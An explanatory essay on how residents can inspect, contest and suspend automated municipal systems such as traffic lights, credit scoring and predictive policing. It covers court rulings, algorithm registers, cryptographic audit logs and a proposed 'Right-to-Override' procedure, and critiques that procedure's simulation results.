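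A German bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a software flag on a person would be an automated decision if the official reviewing it nearly always agrees.

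In February 2025 the court ruled that such a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her a poor risk. Giving her a formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides what the customer may see. Under this rule, Loomis could have asked what his score would have been with six arrests instead of 12.

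Both rulings concern the GDPR, which doesn't apply when police process data to prevent or investigate crime. A separate directive covers that work and also restricts fully automated decisions, but it doesn't give people the same express right to learn the logic behind them. It also lets countries refuse requests for access when answering could harm an investigation.

### Permission to buy

Some American cities regulate surveillance technology before anyone complains about it. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance required city departments to publish a policy and an impact report, and get the elected board's approval, before acquiring such technology. It also banned them from using facial recognition and let residents sue to stop violations. A resident who sues has to prove only that the city skipped a required step, not that a camera harmed them. In 2024, however, voters loosened these rules by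 passing a measure that lets the police start using a new surveillance technology and submit a policy within a year.

A council's strongest tool may be its budget. In *Cities have power over surveillance technology* (Lawrence, 2026), a former police chief advises local governments that want to limit number-plate readers to start by tracing the money that pays for them.

Atlanta is considering an outright ban on AI weapons, proposed by city council member Liliana Bakhtiari. WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026) reports that her Human Authority over Lethal Technology (H.A.L.T.) Act would stop the city from buying or accepting weaponised AI systems and autonomous weapons. Bakhtiari says it would also ban drones that fire Tasers, which an executive at Axon, the maker of Tasers, has described as a future possibility.

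Bakhtiari acknowledges that Atlanta isn't considering such weapons now, so the act would change nothing immediately. But it is easiest to pass now, before a police department has bought the equipment and trained people to use it. A ban makes more sense for these weapons than for cameras, because an appeal can't help someone a machine has killed. The proposal doesn't address software that sends an armed officer to the wrong address.

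### Hong Kong and mainland China

In Hong Kong, a resident who wants to know whether SmartView has flagged her can ask the police for her data under the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance. The police can refuse if answering would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. She can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, sue for compensation if a breach of the ordinance has harmed her, or ask a court to review the legality of the cameras. She can also complain about an officer to a police unit, and an independent council monitors the unit's investigations. Most of these remedies depend on her knowing that something happened. A driver who receives a fixed traffic penalty is better off, since she can notify the police that she disputes it and have a magistrate decide.

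Mainland China has quite detailed rules on camera fines, and a 2005 case helped show why it needed them. Du Baoliang, who sold vegetables in Beijing, discovered that the same camera had recorded him 105 times in less than a year for driving on a restricted road. Nobody had told him, and he owed 10,500 yuan. He sued, then withdrew the case after the police corrected the penalties. Under the Administrative Penalty Law as revised in 2021, officials must mark cameras clearly, publish their locations and promptly inform the driver, who has a right to respond. They can't use a record as evidence until they have checked it. As written, the law gives drivers more protection than George Han had in New York.

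China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them, and a right to refuse decisions made by software alone. The law covers government bodies as well as companies, but it excuses officials from notifying people where that would impede their duties. In the best-known face recognition case, law professor Guo Bing sued a business, a Hangzhou wildlife park that had required visitors to scan their faces. The courts awarded him about 1,000 yuan and ordered the park to delete his data.

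Challenges to the state's own use of such systems have depended more on publicity and internal discipline. Officials in Zhengzhou turned bank customers' health codes red to confine them at home. The city's disciplinary authorities later found that 1,317 depositors had been affected, and punished five officials. The depositors had noticed within hours because their phones showed the red code.

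## Ways for residents to inspect, contest and stop a system

Suppose Eva, who is 78, waits about 100 seconds every morning to cross a main road on the way to her clinic. Software times the lights, and no person approved that wait. She has no fine to appeal and no legal claim to a shorter wait, but she may want to know why it is so long, make her case to someone who can change the timing, and get the software suspended if it treats many people this way. Researchers and city governments have designed tools for all three. They suit her complaint fairly well but would help much less with a neighbour's complaint that the police patrol his street too often.

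### What a register would tell her

An algorithm register is a public list of the software that a government uses to make or inform decisions. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first two in September 2020. Wray (2020) reports in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* that Helsinki's early entries included chatbots that recommended library books, and Amsterdam's included a program that monitors parking. Cath and Jansen (2021) point out in *Dutch Comfort* that the parking entry left out the scanning cars that companies operate in the same city. According to Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Cath and Jansen also noted that the registers left out sensitive uses such as predictive policing.

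Eva would find more today. The Dutch national Algorithm Register absorbed Amsterdam's register in January 2025 and has several entries for "intelligent" traffic lights, which use data from phones and cars as well as road detectors. *(intelligent) Traffic Control Installation*, an entry from the town of Oss, says that the software decides how long each road user waits and that there is no "human in the loop". It also gives an email address and explains that people set limits, such as the longest time a light can stay green, and that a separate safety program does the work of a conflict monitor.

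The entry doesn't give the limits. The Algorithm Register's *Intelligent Traffic Control System (iVRI) at traffic lights*, an entry from Rijswijk updated in August 2026, explains that a bus has priority over a car and that several cars may have priority over one lorry, but it also gives no numbers and doesn't rank pedestrians. Eva would learn that someone set limits that affect her wait, but not what those limits are. Adding a field with the longest permitted wait at each crossing would help her more than the rest of the entry.

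Public bodies also disagree about how serious such systems are. The province of Zuid-Holland describes its lights in nearly the same words as Oss in the Algorithm Register's *(Intelligent) Traffic control installation (I-VRI)*, but puts them in the highest risk category. Amsterdam's entry, the Algorithm Register's *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)*, describes the impact of the city's lights as low.

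| Public body | Category it chose | Impact assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oss | Other algorithms | Blank | In use |
| Rijswijk | Impactful algorithms | Blank | In use |
| Zuid-Holland | High-risk AI system | Data protection only | In use |
| Amsterdam | Other algorithms | Blank | Out of use |

The Dutch algorithm register has grown quickly but is probably still far from complete. In December 2023, bodies under the Dutch infrastructure ministry had registered one algorithm between them, according to the ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023). A year later, Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) called the promise of a complete register by 2025 unattainable. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026) counts more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 organisations,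 an average of between two and three each. Nobody can calculate the missing share without a complete list of the algorithms these organisations use.

Britain has a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Peljto and colleagues report that the government launched it in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. It isn't compulsory for city councils or local police forces. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must go into a public database, but those for law enforcement go into a section the public can't see. Eva's neighbour may therefore find nothing about the software behind the patrols.

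### Who reads the registers

For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people from Dutch public bodies, oversight authorities and campaign groups. The authorities and campaigners, who should be the most interested readers, did not find the registers useful. But the registers had some effect on the public bodies. To fill in an entry, which Nieuwenhuizen calls a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", officials must ask why they use a system and what could go wrong, and some may be asking for the first time.

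de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried to use one city's register to work out how a complaint would travel. They chose a program that helps staff decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, and asked city staff, ombudsman staff and campaigners to map everything around it. The register recorded that the city had assessed the program's effect on fundamental rights, but not what the assessment found. When the researchers obtained the document, its answer about errors was that they happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". They also found it possible that staff handled complaints one at a time and never looked for a pattern.

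Only eight people took part, and the program had nothing to do with traffic, but the gaps in the documents don't depend on the number of participants. One ombudsman staff member said that the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power" and that an ombudsman cares more about how a citizen is affected than about how the system works.

### Proving that the city followed its own rule

Suppose the traffic department tells Eva that every crossing opens within 120 seconds. She may wonder whether it wrote that rule after she complained. *Accountable algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how a government could prove that it fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone, even if it keeps the rule secret.

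The method starts with a cryptographic commitment, which Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares to a sealed envelope. On 1 January the department puts the rule and a long random number through a standard mathematical function H, which turns them into a short string of characters:

fingerprint = H(rule, random number)

The department publishes the fingerprint and keeps the rule and the random number secret. In practice nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the rule, or find another rule that produces the same fingerprint. If a judge later asks to see the rule, the department hands it over with the random number, and the judge recomputes the fingerprint. If the department had changed the rule from 90 to 120 seconds in March, the fingerprints wouldn't match. Without the random number, anyone could discover the rule by computing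 the fingerprint for each of the 151 limits from 30 to 180 seconds and seeing which one matches.

The department also needs a log of decisions that it can't quietly rewrite. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's fingerprint in each new one:

fingerprint of entry 500 = H(entry 500, fingerprint of entry 499)

If someone changes entry 300, every fingerprint from 300 onwards changes too. The department publishes the latest fingerprint each night, so anyone who saved last night's can detect the change.

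The last step is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For Eva's crossing, it would show that the rule in the envelope, applied to the logged detector readings, produced the logged green times. She could check the proof with free software, or ask somebody else to, without seeing the rule. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk by Joshua Kroll, describes audit logs of this kind that the public can verify.

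Such a proof would show that the city was consistent, but not that it was fair. If the rule allows a wait of 120 seconds outside Eva's clinic and 45 seconds outside the stock exchange, both crossings pass. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a summary by Kroll and colleagues of their work, presents consistency as a basis for investigating other matters, such as discrimination, but doesn't claim that it settles them. The proof also depends on what enters the log. If the crossing button sticks and registers only Eva's third press, the log will show a wait of 70 seconds when she stood there for 100, though she can detect the error by timing the wait herself.

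Most of this is unnecessary for traffic lights, because the city can publish the limit. The method is more useful where a city has a reason for secrecy. A police force could commit to its patrol software at the start of each month and later prove that a patrol order came from that software and not from an officer with a grudge. An LSE blog post argues that a computer's decisions can be much easier to review than those of a team of bureaucrats, and in this respect that is right. But software that keeps sending patrols to wherever it sent them before, as in the urn model, would pass every check. The proof also wouldn't show where the officers actually drove.

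*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further and proposes public audits of secret data under secret rules. These audits could expose a police force that breaks its own rules, but they can't help residents object to rules they don't know.

### Designing for disputes

To shorten Eva's wait, someone has to be able to change the system in response to what she tells them. A better proof wouldn't shorten it. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) calls a system contestable if people can intervene throughout its life and a set procedure connects the people it affects with the people who control it.

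In Amsterdam, cars with cameras patrol for unpaid parking. Software reads each number plate and checks it against a national parking register. A driver who hasn't paid has five minutes after the scan to do so. An inspector then looks at four photographs to see whether, for example, the car was only unloading, and sends a colleague on a scooter if in doubt. A driver who gets a fine can see the photographs on a website and appeal there within six weeks. On paper, this is much better than the procedure George Han faced over New York's bus cameras.

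The same cars also look for stolen vehicles and others that the police or prosecutors are seeking. So a parking enforcement system also does police work, while the website is for contesting fines.

Alfrink and colleagues made a two-minute film about an imaginary camera car that looks for rubbish in the streets. In the film, residents who object to the car get an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and receive a decision. The city then improves the system. The researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI and asked what would prevent this process from happening. The study provides evidence about obstacles inside a city government, but it doesn't show whether contestable systems work, because no resident tested the procedure.

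The officials named many obstacles. Supplier contracts typically run for three years, and the city sometimes can't add new requirements until the next contract. A successful pilot can take three to five years to reach daily use. Elections change policy, but nobody routinely checks whether the software still follows the old policy. One official said that when ten people make the same complaint, the city should suspect a problem but tends to treat them as ten difficult people.

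The researchers used the interviews to draw up five routes by which residents could influence a system. Residents can appeal a decision, take part in developing the software, or take part in making the policy behind it. The other two routes report patterns across many appeals, one to the developers and the other to the policymakers. Appealing a single decision is useless to Eva, because nobody can give her back the 100 seconds she lost on Tuesday. She needs someone to notice that 40 people have complained about the same crossing and ask whether the fault is in the software or in the limit the council allowed. The two routes for reporting such patterns were among the least developed in Amsterdam.

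Relying on complaint counts can be unfair. The officials described "reporting inequality", in which affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and so get better service. The idea of detecting rubbish by camera was partly meant to correct this, since cameras can detect rubbish that nobody reports. A city that adjusted its crossings by the number of complaints would also favour affluent neighbourhoods, and a log of pedestrian waiting times could help correct that.

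### Boards that advise and officials who decide

Several bodies might take up Eva's case. Dutch municipal ombudsmen have a mandate from the city council, and the city must cooperate with their investigations. But the civil servants told Alfrink and colleagues that many such bodies react to incidents and can't investigate a system on their own initiative. Amsterdam also has a commission on personal data, which must review any planned algorithm that processes such data or counts as high-risk. It advises the city's executive, and its remit has explicitly included algorithms and digital rights since December 2021.

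Oakland, California, has one of the best-known resident boards, the nine-member Privacy Advisory Commission, which reviews the rules for surveillance technology before the elected council votes on them. In January 2021 the council banned predictive policing software and several kinds of biometric surveillance. This suggests that a city with such a board can refuse a technology altogether, though we can't tell from one city how much the board contributed. The council may reject the commission's advice, and the commission can't switch off a system that is already running. Because it deals with surveillance, it wouldn't normally consider a complaint about a long wait at a crossing.

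PONT Data&Privacy's *Amsterdam will not use intelligent traffic lights for now* (2025) reports that Amsterdam gave up the lights for the time being because of the risk to privacy. The Dutch data protection authority had warned the infrastructure minister in June 2021, about three and a half years before that report, that such lights might be processing personal data, and it wrote again in March 2024 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Opvolging eerdere brief over VerkeersRegelInstallaties en mogelijke verwerking van persoonsgegevens* (2024)). The complaint came from a national regulator and concerned phone data rather than waiting times. Other places, such as Rijswijk, still use similar lights.

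### The Right-to-Override

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes a standing procedure for suspending the software that runs traffic signals, electricity supply and the heating and ventilation of buildings. Any resident may ask for an override. Three kinds of authority can grant one, each for a limited time:

| Action | Who can take it | Grounds | Longest duration |
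|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | The engineer on duty | Immediate danger to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service has passed its limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board that includes community representatives | The harm is serious, persistent or built into the system | 30 days |

The engineer can act before all the evidence is available. The official and the board must cite a measurement that has crossed a threshold adopted in advance. A board hold also requires a public notice and a plan for fixing the problem. Every override produces a log and a public report.

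One of the measurements is the disparity ratio, which compares the harm to a chosen group with the harm to everyone else:

D = (harm to the group ÷ its baseline) ÷ (harm to others ÷ their baseline)

For electricity, the harm is the energy that customers needed but didn't get, and the baseline is their demand. For crossings, the harm could be total waiting time, and the baseline could be the number of people who crossed. Suppose 200 people a day cross near clinics and care homes and wait a total of 18,000 seconds, an average of 90 seconds each. Another 1,000 people cross elsewhere and wait a total of 60,000 seconds, an average of 60 each. D is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which is above Mushkani's illustrative limit of 1.2, so the city official could suspend the software.

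If everyone in the city waited 100 seconds, D would be 1 and nothing would happen. Other triggers are meant to cover such cases. The suggested defaults include a group lacking access to something for 30 minutes in a day, and a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 hours, or roughly one every 14 months. In the traffic simulation, a median pedestrian wait of more than 60 seconds near sensitive sites also counts as a trigger. Mushkani wants each city to set its own thresholds after public deliberation.

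An override switches the lights to a safe fallback, in this case a fixed timing plan that opens every crossing to pedestrians in every cycle, keeps none of them waiting at red for more than 60 seconds, and gives buses priority. The city would also rehearse overrides with community groups and run the controller in shadow mode before it goes live. Eva would have somewhere to send her request and a threshold to compare her crossing with. But the proposal sets no deadline for answering her. Its time limits apply only to how long an override lasts.

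### What the simulations found

Mushkani simulated a grid of 16 junctions with one bus route. The ordinary controller tried to move as much traffic as possible.

| | Ordinary controller | With the Right-to-Override |
|---|---|---|
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds |
| Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 seconds | 54.6 seconds |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 seconds | 54.2 seconds |
| Mean deviation from planned gap between buses | 1.59 minutes | 0.87 minutes |

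On these averages, each pedestrian saves about 48 seconds and each vehicle loses six. If each vehicle carries one person, the change saves time overall wherever there is more than about one pedestrian for every eight vehicles, so it suits a town centre but perhaps not a ring road.

The data are synthetic, though, and the results have no confidence intervals. Community groups and city staff helped choose what to measure, but they supplied no records from real streets and didn't endorse the thresholds.

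The pedestrian waits are also oddly long. If people arrive at random moments and no red lasts more than 60 seconds, at least half of them should wait 30 seconds or less. Perhaps the figures count people who crossed two roads, or perhaps they include the time before the fallback took over, in which case the fallback may work better than the table suggests.

The choice of comparison is a more serious weakness, because the ordinary controller had no limit on pedestrian waits and almost any protection would have looked good beside it. A city could build a 60-second limit into the controller itself, as Xu, Bika and Levin did, and seldom need the override. If the override activates every morning outside Eva's clinic, the council should change the ordinary rule.

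### A cap that protects one group

Mushkani's electricity simulation shows a problem with the disparity ratio, which can fall even when total power cuts do not. A shortage forced cuts of about 76.5 megawatt-hours with or without the override. Without the override, protected customers, who had medical or accessibility needs, lost 49.7 megawatt-hours and general customers lost 26.8. With it, protected customers lost 14.2 and general customers lost 62.3. The ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69.

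A ratio of 0.69 would be good for someone who depends on a lift or a breathing machine, but it means that general customers lost power at 1.45 times the rate of the protected group (1 ÷ 0.69). If the city had named general customers as the protected group, this outcome would have broken the limit of 1.2. The formula limits unfairness in only one direction, so whoever names the protected group has a great deal of power. The city could add a lower limit, such as 0.83 (1 ÷ 1.2). It might decide that people with medical needs deserve fewer outages anyway, but then it should say so openly.

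Mushkani also offers a guarantee that if the fallback keeps the ratio below the cap at every moment, the ratio for the whole period stays below it too. The guarantee applies only while the fallback is running, and only if the fallback enforces the cap, which a fixed timing plan for traffic lights doesn't do.

Even then the proof has a gap, because it adds up the moments as if the two groups were always present in the same proportions. Suppose everyone waits 90 seconds at rush hour and 30 seconds at midday:

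| | People at rush hour | People at midday | Average wait over the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near clinics | 90 | 10 | 84 seconds |
| Elsewhere | 10 | 90 | 36 seconds |

The ratio is 1 at both rush hour and midday, but 2.3 (84 ÷ 36) for the whole day. The guarantee holds if each group's share of the total stays the same throughout. Otherwise the city has to check the cumulative figure directly, which is easy enough.

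A board hold can expire before the problem is fixed. It lasts 30 days, while Amsterdam's officials described contracts that the city sometimes can't change for up to three years. If the supplier hasn't fixed the controller by day 31, Eva will be back to waiting 100 seconds unless the board can renew the hold. Repeated renewals, however, would amount to a ban that nobody voted for.

### Strategic complaints and organised groups

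People can also use a right to stop a system for their own ends. Shopkeepers may use it to slow traffic past their windows, and a drivers' club may try to override every bus lane. Mushkani acknowledges the danger of such strategic overrides but leaves protections against them to be designed in real deployments.

His proposal partly addresses this already, because the municipal pause and the board hold depend on measurements such as the median wait, not on the number of complaints. Using measurements also reduces reporting inequality, since the detectors count people who would never write to the council.

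But people can manipulate measurements. Suppose 40 people use Eva's crossing in an hour, and 15 of them wait for more than a minute. The median wait is below the 60-second limit. If 11 volunteers each arrive just after the crossing closes and also wait more than a minute, 26 of 51 people have waited that long, and the median is above the limit. Measuring over a month would make this trick very tedious, but it would also slow the response to real problems. An engineer can still make an emergency stop without waiting for the monthly figure.

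The board is easier to capture than the detectors. Amsterdam's officials complained that the same confident people turn up to every consultation, and that those with technical or legal knowledge can dominate the discussion. The city sometimes pays residents to take part, or holds events at festivals and community centres. In his earlier paper on reasonableness, Mushkani suggests tracking how many people take part in setting thresholds and how diverse they are, which would at least reveal the problem. A city could also draw some board members by lot. The board still wouldn't be neutral, but neither is the present arrangement, in which a traffic department and its supplier can decide how long Eva waits without consulting anyone.

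### Why patrols are harder to stop

Mushkani's proposal doesn't cover policing, and the first obstacle to extending it would be secrecy. Digital Government quotes staff at the ACM, a Dutch regulator, who describe some of their algorithms only in broad terms because full details could undermine enforcement. Police forces have the same worry, with some justification, since tonight's patrol plan would be far more useful to a burglar than last year's. A force could publish its forecasts after a delay and let a few board members with security clearance see current ones. Commitments would then let the public check that the force hadn't altered the forecasts before releasing them.

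The disparity ratio is harder to fix because it depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose districts A and B each have 10,000 residents. Police make 600 stops in A and 200 in B, and record 300 crimes in A and 100 in B. Measured per resident, D for district A is 3, far above the limit. Measured per recorded crime, it is 1, which is within the limit, so no action follows. The police would prefer the second baseline, but some of the crimes in A were recorded only because patrols went there. A victim survey could supply a better baseline, although it would miss drug offences and take months. For crossings, hardly anyone would dispute dividing by the number of people who crossed.

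The city also needs something to switch to when it stops a system. For live facial recognition this is fairly simple, because the police can turn off the matching and go back to the methods they used a few years ago. They would catch fewer wanted people, but officers would know how to work without it. Replacing a system that directs patrols is harder, because the cars still have to go somewhere. Cancelling the patrols would leave some victims without protection. Going back to an analyst's map would mean using many of the same records, which might bring back the same bias. Sending patrols only where residents call would favour districts that trust the police.

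A supporter of the Right-to-Override could reply that a fallback doesn't have to be ideal, since flashing red lights are also a poor way to run a junction. A police force could adopt a simple plan in advance, such as answering calls as usual and allocating spare patrol time among districts by lottery, and try it for a few weeks. The lottery would also produce useful data, because it would send officers to places the forecast leaves out. But a district in the middle of a run of stabbings would get no priority over a quiet one for that spare time, and its residents would have good reason to ask for the override to be reversed.
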